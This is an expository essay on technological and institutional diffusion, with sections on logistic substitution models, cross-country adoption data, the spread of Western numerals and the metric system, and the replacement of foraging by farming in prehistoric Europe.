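# Does any single technology or institution ever displace all its rivals?

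## What it means to displace every rival, and how things spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technique or institution from adopter to adopter over time. Sociologists were plotting it by the 1930s, and economists took it up in the 1950s with work on hybrid maize in the American Midwest. Much of the research since then concerns how fast a new thing spreads and which countries or firms get it first. Knowing how fast it spreads is not enough to tell whether it will ever displace all its older rivals.

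A few technologies and institutions have come very close to displacing all their rivals, but spreading everywhere seems to be far more common than driving everything else out. Western numerals, farming and the sovereign state look like the strongest candidates for near-total displacement. By contrast, some energy sources grew up alongside older ones, empires took whole regions but never the world, and particular governments restricted or refused some techniques, including firearms and nuclear power. How well this answer holds depends a good deal on what one counts.

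### Reach, share of use and displacement

Reach is the share of countries or societies in which a technique or institution is present at all. Grübler's *Time for a Change*, an essay on the timing of diffusion, gives the example of the postage stamp. England introduced the stamp in 1840, and its reach across a sample of 37 independent states in Europe and the Americas was complete close to fifty years later. Reach does not measure how much of each country's mail carried a stamp or how much still travelled under older arrangements.

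A technique's share of use is the fraction of the relevant activity that people do with it rather than with its rivals, such as the fraction of a country's steel made in one kind of furnace. A technique displaces its rivals as their total use falls towards zero. Full reach does not imply displacement, since a newcomer can be present in every country without being dominant in any. Even a high share of use does not imply it, because a rival with 5% of a very large market may be used more than when it had half of a small one.

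The verdict also depends on how broadly one defines the winner and the contest. By Grübler's account, the millions of horses and mules used for transport in the United States, not counting farm animals, practically disappeared from the roads in less than three decades. If the winner is the motor car and the contest is over American roads, that is displacement, or very nearly so. If the winner is the wheeled road vehicle, the change displaced nothing, because carriages and cars both belong to that category. If the winner is the petrol car, displacement is incomplete, because electric cars now share the road. It is also incomplete if the contest includes all the ways people travel, because the car has not eliminated trains or aircraft.

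None of these descriptions is wrong, but a claim of total displacement means little until whoever makes it names both the winner and the activity. It is tempting to choose the level of description only after seeing which one gives the more striking result.

Horses also kept some work, such as racing and ceremony, even where they were most thoroughly replaced. A niche is a place or purpose that the winner serves badly, which lets a displaced rival survive there. Most arguments about whether one thing has "completely" replaced another are about niches.

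### The logistic substitution model

The usual mathematical description of one thing replacing another comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, who reported that it fitted a wide variety of historical substitutions remarkably well. Write f for the newcomer's share of use at time t, so that the old technique has the remaining 1 − f. Then

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t0))

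The left-hand side is the ratio of new use to old, which grows by the same percentage every year. The two are equal at time t0, and k sets the speed of the change. The newcomer's share, f, grows at a rate of k·f·(1 − f) per year. This growth is slow at the start, when there are few users to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again at the end, when few users of the old technique remain to convert. Plotted against time, the share follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

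Suppose a newcomer takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of use. The ratio of new to old then rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. If the ratio grows at a constant rate k, then exp(30k) = 81, so k = ln(81)/30, or about 0.146, which means that the ratio rises by roughly 16% a year. Going from 90% to 99% raises the ratio from 9 to 99, an 11-fold increase, which takes ln(11)/0.146, or about 16 more years. The steps to 99.9% and then 99.99% each take about another 16 years. Counting from 50%, the newcomer reaches 90% after 15 years, 99% after 31 and 99.9% after 47. Its share keeps approaching 100% but never reaches it.

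Thirty years is a realistic estimate of how long a technology or social change takes to spread. Grübler collected 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States and measured how long each took to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent. The averages for the full collection and for a smaller set of 117 cases were between forty and sixty years, with a spread about as large as the average, and the most common durations were between fifteen and thirty years. Cars replaced horses in twelve years. He warns that short-lived phenomena such as clothing fashions are probably underrepresented, so changes in general may well spread faster than his sample suggests.

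His percentages are not all shares of use. The American canal network went from 10% to 90% in 31 years, almost exactly as in the worked example. But here 100% is the network's greatest length, a little over 4,000 miles in 1851, not its share of the country's freight. Canals completed their S-curve, and then railways drove them into rapid decline.

The curve often has this shape, but the reasons are less settled. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo sort the explanations into two groups. The first group relies on differences between adopters. For example, a large firm with a skilled workforce finds a new machine worthwhile years before a small one does. The second relies on adopters influencing each other. News and experience may pass between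 them like an infection, or early users may take so much of the profit that latecomers gain less by following. Both kinds of explanation can produce much the same curve, so a good fit is not enough to tell which one applies. The pattern is also not limited to useful inventions. When farm labourers in England attacked threshing machines in 1830, the attacks followed a logistic curve that, by Grübler's estimate, went from 10% to 90% in 13 days.

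When adopters influence each other, an option can become more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this condition, called increasing returns, in the 1980s. Lock-in is the state in which no single adopter gains by switching to a rival, even if the rival would serve all of them better. Grübler points out that under such conditions a series of small, even random, early events can determine the winner, which need not be the best candidate. A steep S-curve is therefore poor evidence of merit, but it may still be evidence about displacement. Under increasing returns, every user who leaves the losing side makes it less attractive to those who stay, which makes it harder for rivals to coexist for long.

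The last few percent of a substitution matter most to the question of total displacement, but the substitution model is least useful there. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978), which used the model to forecast energy supplies, assumes that once the new has replaced a few percent of the old, the substitution "will proceed to completion". Because the model assumes completion, it cannot be cited as evidence that substitutions complete.

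The formula also assumes that every remaining user of the old technique is equally open to conversion, but in a permanent niche some users will never switch. Early data are little help in detecting such a niche. If two markets have the same speed and midpoint, but the newcomer will eventually take all of the first and only 95% of the second, then when it has 10% of the first it has 9.5% of the second. An analyst can add the ceiling to the formula as a third unknown, as Grübler does for the canals, but an estimate of the ceiling is unreliable until the curve has visibly begun to flatten, and by then the forecast is hardly needed. Even very late data don't settle the question. In the worked example, 0.1% of use remains with the old technique after 47 years, and the curve looks the same whether those users will switch next year or never.

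With three or more competitors, the simple formula cannot hold for all of them at once, because their shares would not add up to 100%. Marchetti and colleagues therefore assign the remaining share to the oldest competitor still growing. A technique can then beat its predecessor but never take the whole market, because its own successor overtakes it while it is still growing. Something like this happened in American steelmaking, where the leading process changed over the decades and Grübler finds as many as four competing at the same time. The old crucible process was replaced in less than two decades, while the electric arc furnace took nearly seven to spread.

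### What large samples of countries show

Individual curves like these are easy to collect and easy to choose selectively. For a broader view, economists use data on many technologies in many countries. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) introduced the main data set, CHAT (Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology), which covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over the last 200 years. Its measures include telephones per head and tonnes of steel from a given type of furnace.

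In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they found a mean lag of 45 years, with newer technologies arriving faster than older ones. An earlier draft with the same title (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) lists the technologies, which include steamships, railways, the telegraph, mobile phones, the internet and MRI scanners.

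Comin and Hobijn inferred the lags from the bend in each country's usage curve, not from records of when each technology first arrived. Use of a new technology tends to climb steeply in the first years and then settle to a steadier pace, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. For steam and motor merchant ships, the draft's method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, against a first American steamboat patent in 1788. Of 1,278 combinations of technology and country with enough data, 836 gave an estimate that was both plausible and reasonably precise. Many of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Among the usable estimates, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries 18%.

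Fink and colleagues extended the exercise to 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network. They found a mean lag of 41 years, with averages for individual technologies ranging from 117 years for spinning spindles to 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. The two studies share much of their data and most of their method, so the closeness of their means, 41 and 45 years, is weaker confirmation than it appears.

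These studies measure both the arrival of a technology and its intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses the technology once it has it, after allowing for the size of its economy. Intensity is different from share of use. In a country with very few telephones and no other means of talking at a distance, the telephone's share of that activity is complete but its intensity is low. Gaps in intensity between countries can be large. According to Comin and colleagues, France reached the American telephone density of 1910 45 years later, Brazil 65 years later and India 90 years later, and Tanzania had still not reached it when they wrote. All of these countries had telephones, so a map of the technology's reach would not show these differences.

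Comin and Mestieri (2017) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that newer technologies have reached poor countries sooner after invention than older ones did, but have caught on less there relative to Western countries. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, comparing 17 "Western" countries (including Japan) with the rest. With each later year of invention, the adoption lag shrank by 0.76% in the Western countries and by 1.06% elsewhere, so the lags converged. But intensity of use in the other countries, relative to the Western average, fell by 0.50% with each later year of invention, which compounds to a drop of about 40% over a century.

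Fink and colleagues find that average intensity in developing economies is about 53% of the level in advanced ones. One of their regressions gives 44%, so the estimate is no more precise than "about half". For cars, it is nearer a quarter. They also report that the gap closes for technologies from after 1990, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced level for 4G. That result is based on three generations of mobile network, and the underlying statistic is the number of people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

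Grübler had noticed the same pattern within a single technology, the car. Countries that started later adopted it faster but appeared to be levelling off at fewer cars per person. Americans began to adopt the car rapidly around 1910, the British around 1930 and the Japanese in the 1950s. When Grübler wrote, the three countries had almost 600, about 400 and about 300 cars per thousand people. Ceilings are hard to estimate, however, so the later starters may not really have been levelling off.

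The S-curve also often fails to describe how intensively a technology is used. Comin and colleagues tried to fit a logistic curve to each of 5,700 combinations of technology and country, and concluded that 3,507 of them, a little over 60%, did not follow one. In 23% of cases they could not fit a curve, usually because the data curved too little. In another 1,171 they judged that the technology had no fixed ceiling to approach. Air travel per head and electricity per head, for example, keep growing. This judgment was more a decision about whole classes of technology, such as cars or televisions, than a test of each curve, so a stricter reader might not count all 1,171 cases.

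The finding limits the substitution model without refuting it. Fisher and Pry's formula describes a share, which cannot exceed 100%, whereas most of the CHAT measures are quantities per head, which have no such limit. Where Comin and colleagues do plot something like a share, the fraction of cultivated land under modern crop varieties, the familiar S-curve appears. The logistic curve describes fairly well who has switched to a technology, but not how much they then use it. If 90% of households own a technology, it doesn't follow that 90% of the activity is done with it.

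### Successes, and the fate of the losers

All of these averages describe technologies that spread successfully. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 from the 104 in the version of CHAT they used because the data covered a broad range of rich and poor countries and captured the early phase of diffusion. They then assumed that the 25 were representative of everything people invented in the period. Fink and colleagues likewise kept to major technologies that both rich and poor economies had widely adopted. These choices are sensible for explaining national incomes. But a technology must have spread to be included in such a sample, so we can't use the sample to estimate how often technologies spread.

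The missing cases are probably the great majority. Grübler writes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters. His example is the wood-burning steam locomotive, which threw out sparks and set fire to American forests and towns. During the nineteenth century, inventors and entrepreneurs patented more than a thousand devices to catch the sparks, but none solved the problem. It ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. The mean lag of 45 years excludes failed inventions like these, and if a technique reached thirty countries and spread no further, the mean includes only those thirty.

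The samples also record adoption, and a rise in the use of one thing is weak evidence about the use of another. CHAT does, however, include some technologies in decline. For 17 of 116 technologies, Comin and colleagues found that use was falling in at least half of the countries with a fitted curve. These include sailing ships, cheques and two older ways of making steel, the Bessemer converter and the open-hearth furnace. Telegrams are not among the 17, although better technologies had overtaken them in some countries.

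Falling use does not prove that a technology has been displaced. Use of pesticides and of an operation for varicose veins also fell, though neither had an obviously superior successor. In other cases, such as cars in Tanzania, use per head fell only because the population was growing faster than the technology. Comin and colleagues counted 929 combinations of technology and country in which use declined. They decided against examining each one for displacement because so much of the classification would have been arbitrary. Instead, they used a rule of thumb and assumed that something better had come along if use of a technology was falling in most countries.

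## How Western numerals replaced nearly all other written numbers

The digits 0 to 9 have come about as close to displacing every rival as anything people have invented. In *Numerical Notation* (2010), the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis counts about a hundred distinct systems of written numbers over the past five thousand years. Most literate people can now read the digits, as can many people who cannot read anything else, and he sees no rival with a reasonable chance of replacing them soon. He calls them Western numerals, despite their Indian and Arabic ancestry, because the scripts of Hindi and Arabic have their own, differently shaped digits.

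The ability to read Western numerals shows how widely they have spread, not what share of written numbers use them. But few other notations remain in general use. The usual explanation, that Western numerals were simply better, is partly right but fits some of the evidence badly.

### Additive and positional numbers

In Roman numerals, 780 is DCCLXXX. D stands for 500, each C for 100, L for 50 and each X for 10, and the reader adds them up. The Greek alphabetic system is also additive, but it has a separate letter for each multiple of one, ten and a hundred, so 780 takes only two letters, ψ (psi) for 700 and π (pi) for 80. In both systems, a sign has the same value wherever it stands, so ψπ and πψ both add up to 780.

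Western numerals are positional. The 7 in 780 means seven hundred because two digits follow it, while in 870 it means seventy. A positional system usually needs a zero to hold an empty place, such as the units in 780, whereas Greek and Roman numerals write that number with no sign for the units.

Chrisomalis also classifies systems by how they show the amount at each level. Roman numerals are cumulative, meaning they repeat a sign, as in XXX for 30. Greek and Western numerals are ciphered, meaning a single sign stands for the whole amount at a level. He therefore calls the Greek system ciphered-additive and the Western one ciphered-positional. The classical Chinese system multiplies pairs of signs, writing 780 with the signs for 7, 100, 8 and 10.

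### What replaced what

*The Comparative History of Numerical Notation* (Chrisomalis, 2003), a doctoral thesis that later became a book, tabulates 84 cases in which one numeral system died out and another replaced it. In 47 of them, the successor was ciphered-positional, the structure that Western numerals share with the Arabic and Indian digits.

Positional systems almost never lost to additive ones. Chrisomalis finds two exceptions and considers both partial. Scribes in the Mesopotamian city of Mari occasionally used a partly positional notation, which the ordinary Babylonian additive one replaced after Babylon conquered the city. Much later, after Alexander the Great took Mesopotamia, the Greek alphabetic numerals replaced the positional system of the Babylonian astronomers, though Greek astronomers kept the Babylonian method for writing fractions.

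The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that better notations steadily replaced worse ones. In 12 of the 47 cases, the losing system was already ciphered-positional, so its structure cannot explain why it lost. Of the 66 additive systems that died out, 35 gave way to another additive system and 31 to a positional one. Roman numerals replaced Etruscan numerals, which had the same structure, and Chrisomalis sees no possible explanation except Rome's rise and the Etruscans' decline.

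The table also probably does not record 84 separate contests. The Maya, Aztec and Inka systems all disappeared after the Spanish conquest, and their disappearance is weak evidence about the merits of any of them. Chrisomalis argues in the later book that each event of change is essentially independent of the others and that the events can therefore be analysed statistically, but this seems to overstate their independence.

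### Were the digits simply better?

Chrisomalis measures a notation's efficiency in three ways: how many signs it takes on average to write a number, how many signs a user must learn, and how large a number the notation can express.

| Notation | 780 | Average signs per number, 1 to 999 | Signs to learn | Usual upper limit for systems of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman | DCCLXXX | about 7.5 | 7 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
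| Greek alphabetic | ψπ | 2.70 | 27 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Chinese classical | 七百八十 | about 4.5 | 12 to 14 | 100,000 or more |
| Western | 780 | 2.89 | 10 | none |

The Roman average leaves out subtractive forms such as IX, which shorten some numbers.

Western numerals average 2.89 digits for the numbers from 1 to 999, because 9 numbers have one digit, 90 have two and 900 have three, making 2,889 digits in all. Ciphered-additive systems, such as the Greek and Georgian alphabetic numerals, don't need the 189 zeros included in that total, so their average is 2.70 signs. Georgian numerals were therefore slightly shorter than Western ones, but they had largely gone out of use by about 1600.

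Conciseness alone can't explain why Western numerals replaced the alphabetic systems. Chrisomalis suspects that the difference in length is too small for users to care about. Western numerals are, however, much more concise than Roman numerals.

Western numerals do well on the other two measures but don't always come first. Their ten signs are far fewer than the 27 in the Greek system, but Roman numerals need only seven, and a literate Greek already knew nearly all the letters. Unlimited range helps mathematicians, but most numbers people write are below 1,000, and users of an additive system could usually extend it when they had to. The Romans, for example, drew a bar over a numeral to multiply it by a thousand. Chrisomalis calls the Western system a good compromise, which seems fair, but that doesn't guarantee that a system will replace all the others.

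In an interview with Grace East about his 2020 book *Reckonings*, Chrisomalis says that hardly anyone used Roman numerals for arithmetic, the task for which they are often called hopeless. The Romans calculated with pebbles on a board and wrote down the result. Most societies with formal arithmetic also calculated and recorded separately, and schools in China and Japan still teach the abacus. A notation that makes written calculation easier therefore gives people a reason to switch only if they want to calculate in writing.

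The timing is harder still to explain by efficiency alone. For the thesis, Chrisomalis estimated how many systems were in use in each century since 3000 BC, counting only the 75 or so that lasted at least a hundred years. The number grew slowly until about 800 BC, quickly until the start of the Christian era, and then hardly at all until AD 800. It rose from about 20 then to 32 by 1500. Indian writers had positional digits with a zero by about 600, and the digits had reached Western Europe by the end of the tenth century. So more systems were in use roughly nine hundred years after the supposedly superior notation appeared than when it was new.

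Between 1550 and 1650, 14 numeral systems died out or shrank to vestigial uses. Most of this decline came before European colonial rule was at its height, and some of it had nothing to do with Europe's expansion. The Armenian and Georgian numerals, for instance, declined as the Ottoman Empire spread into the Caucasus.

Good techniques often spread slowly, so the efficiency explanation could still be consistent with a long delay. The simple count of systems also ignores how many people used each one. But if the digits' structure was the same in 1100 as in 1600, something else must have changed in between.

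### Commerce, schooling and print

Chrisomalis attributes the replacement to changes in European society between about 1400 and 1600. As trade and schooling grew, more people learned to read, many of them in their own language instead of Latin. After the middle of the fifteenth century, printers supplied these new readers with books. Printers felt less bound than Latin scribes by the long tradition of Roman numerals, and often used Western numerals for page numbers. Dated coins became much more common from about 1500, and sixteenth-century Bibles began to use Western numerals alongside Roman numerals or instead of them.

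Numerals are mainly a means of communication, so each new reader of Western numerals gave other people more reason to use them. These increasing returns may explain why the numerals remained a minority notation in Europe for five hundred years and then took over quickly. Chrisomalis says in The MIT Press Reader's *Re-counting the Cognitive History of Numerals* that some commentators saw the change within a lifetime.

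As evidence, he reports finding no written complaint from Western Europe that Roman numerals were inefficient until the late seventeenth century, after the digits had replaced them. Such complaints became common only in the nineteenth century. Earlier critics attacked the digits instead. Florence prohibited them in 1299, and for centuries afterwards people objected that they were easy to forge.

The lack of written complaints about older numerals suggests that the standard story, in which a better notation replaced a clumsy one, is partly hindsight. Efficiency may still have mattered, since people often change tools without complaining in writing about the old ones. An accountant who found the digits handier could start using them without explaining why.

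There is good evidence that some merchants and craftsmen learned to calculate with Western numerals. In *Figuring Out* (2021), the historian Raffaele Danna assembled a database of 1,280 manuals that taught them how, 342 of them manuscripts and 938 printed, from 1202 to 1600. A Florentine manual of about 1339 has a typical problem. A mark of silver, which is 8 ounces, costs 75 soldi in Avignon, and the same silver weighs 8¼ ounces by the measure of Genoa. At what price per mark must a merchant sell it in Genoa to break even? He multiplies 8 by 75 to get 600, then divides by 8¼ to get 72 soldi and 8 8⁄11 denari, at 12 denari to the soldo.

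Problems like this one became routine once Italian merchants stayed at home and traded through agents abroad. They had to convert currencies, weights and measures, and their profit could depend on small differences in exchange rates. Danna argues that the digits, together with the new way of writing fractions, suited this work better than anything the merchants already had. A merchant could also check a written calculation without redoing all of it.

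Learning the method took time, and Italian cities developed schools for it. Florence had more than 70 documented masters in over 20 of these schools, which mostly taught boys of about 11 to 13. The schools were called abacus schools, although their manuals almost never explained how to use a counting board.

Even these merchants kept using Roman numerals and counting boards alongside the digits, and in some accounts they used the two kinds of numeral to tell currencies apart. Officials compiling the Florentine tax survey of 1427 made the digits their main notation in the summary reports. Elsewhere the change was much slower. *Why learning numbers was so hard in medieval Europe* (2016) quotes the historian John Crossley, who describes the uptake between 1200 and 1500 as "slow, problematic, and spasmodic". According to Danna's *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* (2026), the digits took nearly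 three centuries to become established in northern Europe, and spread through inland networks of practitioners, not along the sea routes. England was late even by northern standards, and writers there used number words, Roman numerals and digits side by side, according to History Today's *A Brief History of English Numeracy*.

Every text in Danna's database uses the digits, so it can show where people were learning them, but not how fast Roman numerals declined. A reviewer of *Reckonings* argues that data on the adoption and decline of any numeral system are sparse, that much of Chrisomalis's explanation is probably speculative, and that he largely ignores the established research on how innovations spread.

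The two explanations are partly compatible. Chrisomalis himself accepts two points about efficiency, that Roman numerals suited double-entry bookkeeping poorly and that they were too long for dates on coins. Efficiency at a particular job probably best explains why Italian merchants learned the digits in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, but it doesn't explain well why people who never calculated an exchange rate later used them to number pages. The growing number of readers who already knew the digits seems more important in that case.

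### Where other numerals survive

Chrisomalis lists 28 numeral systems that lasted at least a thousand years. Of these, 13 were still in some use in 2000, most of which survive in niches.

Roman numerals are the most familiar of the older numerals still in use. They number kings, popes and Super Bowls, largely because they look old and dignified, and they remain common on clock faces. In the front pages of a book, they let readers tell page ix of the preface from page 9 of the text. Hebrew and Greek letters still serve as numerals in religious writing. Hebrew letters also remain useful in number magic, where Western digits can't replace them because the same characters must both spell a word and give its numerical value.

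Western numerals have replaced Chinese numerals less completely than most others. The classical Chinese signs match the spoken number words and have a cultural importance that helped people resist the Western ones. In 2003, Chrisomalis thought Western numerals had become established in China only within the previous fifty years. In science and technology, people there already used either Western numerals or a positional form of the Chinese ones. Accountants also have a special set of Chinese numerals whose deliberately complicated signs make a figure on a contract or a bill very hard to alter.

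The Eastern Arabic digits, used in much of the Middle East, and the Devanagari digits, which belong to the script of Hindi, are general-purpose numerals with the same ten-digit positional structure and Indian ancestry as Western numerals. If that shared structure is counted as the winner, displacement is very nearly complete. The Western shapes 0 to 9 still have substantial rivals, although Chrisomalis expects those rivals to stay within their own scripts.

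People also still invent new systems. At least six with a different structure appeared in the twentieth century, but none has spread widely. One is a base-20 notation that Inupiaq students in Alaska devised to fit the number words of their language.

### The metric system

The metric system has spread almost as widely as Western numerals but has displaced fewer of its rivals. It began in revolutionary France, most of Europe adopted it during the nineteenth century, and nearly every state has since followed. But Americans still use customary units in daily life, such as miles for roads and pounds for body weight.

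In *Countless ways to count*, the economist Glen Whitman (2025) describes the debate over the metric system in Britain and the United States in the later nineteenth century. Supporters argued that measures should go up in tens because numbers do. Many opponents agreed that the two should match, but wanted to change the numbers instead. The philosopher Herbert Spencer and others favoured counting in twelves, while some proposed eights or sixteens. Neither side got its way. Britain resisted metric measures for nearly another century and still allows exceptions, and the United States never made the switch.

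Whitman accepts that habit is part of the reason, but he also thinks the older units had practical advantages. Halving a quantity repeatedly is easier than dividing it accurately into ten, and a dozen divides evenly by two, three, four and six. Even in metric countries people often buy drinks in half-litres, and a decimal system of time failed early on.

Units of measurement are also harder to replace than written signs. They are built into tools, machines and working habits, so changing them can mean replacing equipment that still works. By contrast, a medieval merchant could learn the digits and keep using Roman numerals in the same ledger. The digits also work well with either set of units, so an American can write 26.2 miles without switching to kilometres.

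## How farming replaced foraging

For most of our species' existence, everyone lived by foraging, which means hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Today almost everyone lives on farmed food. This displacement probably went deeper than any other. It was a far bigger change than new numerals or units of measurement, because it altered what people ate, where they lived and how many of them the land could feed.

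Farming also replaced foraging slowly. It took more than 3,000 years to cross Europe, and in some places farmers and foragers lived as neighbours for centuries. Most of the detailed evidence on how the change happened comes from Europe, where archaeologists have dated many early farming sites and geneticists have recovered DNA from hundreds of skeletons.

### Farming began in many places

People invented farming independently in several parts of the world. According to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves, researchers have identified at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals on their own, and have suggested several more. The earliest cereals with physical marks of domestication are about 12,000 to 11,000 years old. *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication* dates the oldest domesticated squash in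 the American tropics to about 10,000 years ago, and nobody there could have learned the idea from the wheat growers of south-west Asia.

Many farming techniques together replaced foraging, with different crops and animals in each region. No single crop displaced all the others, since wheat, rice and maize all remain staples.

Farming began separately in many places, which suggests that something general favoured it after the last ice age, but researchers still disagree about what it was. In *Unravelling domestication*, Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) argue that no single cause can explain why farming began in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. They also object to dividing societies sharply into foragers and farmers, because many people tended wild plants or combined several ways of getting food.

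People could mix farming and foraging for a very long time, as they did for some 5,000 years in South Asia. The region has evidence of domestic rice from 9,000 years ago, but *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* dates full dependence on farming there to less than 4,000 years ago.

### Migration and learning

Farming can enter a region in two ways. In demic diffusion, farmers move in, raise families and take up more land. In cultural diffusion, local foragers learn to farm, usually from farming neighbours. The two can happen together, and the child of a farmer and a forager may grow up farming.

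In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza proposed a simple model of the first process, called the wave of advance. It rests on an equation from population biology, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher (not the Fisher of Fisher and Pry):

∂N/∂t = D∇²N + rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of farmers per square kilometre at a given place and time. The first term on the right describes people moving from crowded places to emptier ones. The second describes births minus deaths, which add people quickly while land is plentiful and stop adding them when N reaches K, the most farmers the land can support. Together they produce a frontier that advances at a steady speed:

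v = 2√(rD)

Here r is the yearly growth rate of the farming population while land is still plentiful. D measures dispersal in square kilometres per year. It is the average squared distance a person moves in a generation, divided by four times the length of a generation. K does not appear in the formula for speed because the speed depends on the leading edge of the wave, where there are too few farmers to be short of land.

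In *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005) used anthropological studies to estimate population growth at 2.9% to 3.5% a year, the average squared move at 900 to 2,200 km² and a generation at 29 to 35 years. Suppose the growth rate r is 0.03, the average squared move is 1,000 km² and a generation is 30 years. Then the diffusion rate D is 1,000/(4 × 30), or about 8.3 km² a year, and the speed of the frontier v is 2√(0.03 × 8.3), or almost exactly 1 km a year. In this example, a person typically moves about 32 km, once in a lifetime. The growth rate is the more demanding assumption, since a population growing at 3% a year doubles every 23 years, but only the people near the frontier have to sustain it.

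Pinhasi and colleagues also allowed for the years children spend with their parents before moving away. This divides the speed by 1 + rT/2, where T is the generation length, and lowers the speed in the example to about 0.7 km a year. Over the full range of values, their model predicts speeds between 0.6 and 1.1 km a year.

Researchers compared the model's predicted speed with radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites in Europe and the Near East, which imply that farming spread at 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. The model can also explain some regional differences. Farming spread through Scandinavia at only 0.44 to 0.66 km a year, and *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* attributes this to slower population growth among the farmers there.

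The match between model and dates is weak evidence that migration spread farming, because a migration model can give the right speed even if some foragers were learning to farm too. In 2005, Pinhasi and colleagues knew of no model of learning that predicted the right speed, and they thought learning should have been faster, as it seems to have been for pottery. But in later estimates based on speed alone, learning accounted for anything from none to about 40% of the pace.

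### What ancient DNA adds

Migration and learning leave different traces in people's ancestry. If farmers had moved in and never mixed with the local foragers, the later population would descend entirely from the newcomers. If the foragers had learned to farm without any migration, it would still descend from them.

LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, used this difference to estimate how much learning took place in the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. The researchers began with a version of the wave equation for a strip of land 3,000 km long, with farmers at one end and foragers along the rest at a twentieth of the farmers' density. It tracked three groups: farmers descended from the original farmers, farmers descended from foragers, and people who still foraged.

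They then built a more detailed simulation of individual people on a map of Europe. Each year, everyone moved a random distance, typically about 5 km in each direction. People mated, had children, competed for food and died at rates based on Neolithic skeletons, and each carried a simulated chromosome with markers of farmer ancestry. A forager living near farmers had some chance of becoming a farmer. LaPolice and colleagues ran the simulation with different rates of learning and compared the results with the genomes of 618 people who lived in Europe between about 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. In the real genomes, farmer ancestry was high but declined gradually with distance from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, where Europe's first farmers came from.

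The best fit was a very low rate of learning, with about one farmer in a thousand converting a forager to farming each year. LaPolice and colleagues conclude that the rate was below 0.1%, but their separate estimates for different maps and periods range from about 0.07% to 0.13%. The upper limit in an earlier estimate, based on the speed of the advance, was 10%. Fewer than 3% of matings were between farmers and foragers. Learning made the frontier move only about 0.5% faster than migration alone.

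Even a little learning can greatly change the ancestry of a farming population. A forager who takes up farming at the frontier has descendants who also farm there, with empty land ahead of them, so the forager's ancestry multiplies as farming spreads. In the simulations, conversion rates between 0.5% and 10% a year stopped farmer ancestry from spreading across the continent, although the speed of the expansion still came mostly from migration. LaPolice and colleagues therefore warn that an expansion driven by migration need not replace the ancestry of the people in its path. Researchers have inferred that people in south-west Asia learned farming from each other because it spread there with little change in ancestry, but by this argument that evidence is not enough.

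The warning is useful, but it depends on judging migration by how much it contributed to the expansion's speed. If most farmers at the far end of an expansion descended from local foragers, but learning barely quickened the advance, LaPolice and colleagues would call the expansion mainly demic. Someone more interested in who became a farmer could reasonably call it mainly cultural. This doesn't affect their conclusion about Europe, where both the speed of the expansion and the farmers' ancestry point to migration.

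The estimate is also less certain than its narrow statistical margins suggest. No direct data exist on how far prehistoric people moved, and the model cannot distinguish foragers who chose to farm from those forced to by farmers.

A second set of simulations supports the general picture but suggests that the farmers' advance may not have been a smooth wave. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of the farmers' spread along the inland route to central Europe with the genomes of 67 people. In the best-fitting version, farmers and foragers mixed little at first and more as time went on. The farmers' effective population, roughly the number of people passing on their genes, was about five times the foragers'. The simulations also fitted much better if about 2% of the farmers' moves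 were long jumps, averaging 800 km. Farmers may therefore have settled some distant places first and filled in the land between them later.

### Where the advance stalled

Around 5500 BCE, farmers settled the fertile soils in the south of what is now the Netherlands and in parts of Belgium and Germany. The land to the north, with its rivers, peat bogs and dunes, was rich in fish and game but poorly suited to the farmers' methods. People there took up some farming, but for well over a thousand years they still got most of their food from hunting, fishing and gathering. More intensive farming arrived only around 3000 BCE, along with the plough.

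In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in the wetlands and wider region around the lower Rhine and Meuse between 8500 and 1700 BCE. In most of central and western Europe, the arrival of farming cut forager ancestry to less than 30%. In this region it stayed at about 50%, and lasted some 3,000 years longer than in most of the continent.

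The farmer ancestry came mainly through women. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men whom Olalde and colleagues could compare had types common among earlier foragers. But 50 of 71 lineages of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, probably came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues think forager communities took in women from farming groups, who may well have brought knowledge of farming. If so, learning to farm in this region depended on migration, though the migration was small and farmers did not take over the land.

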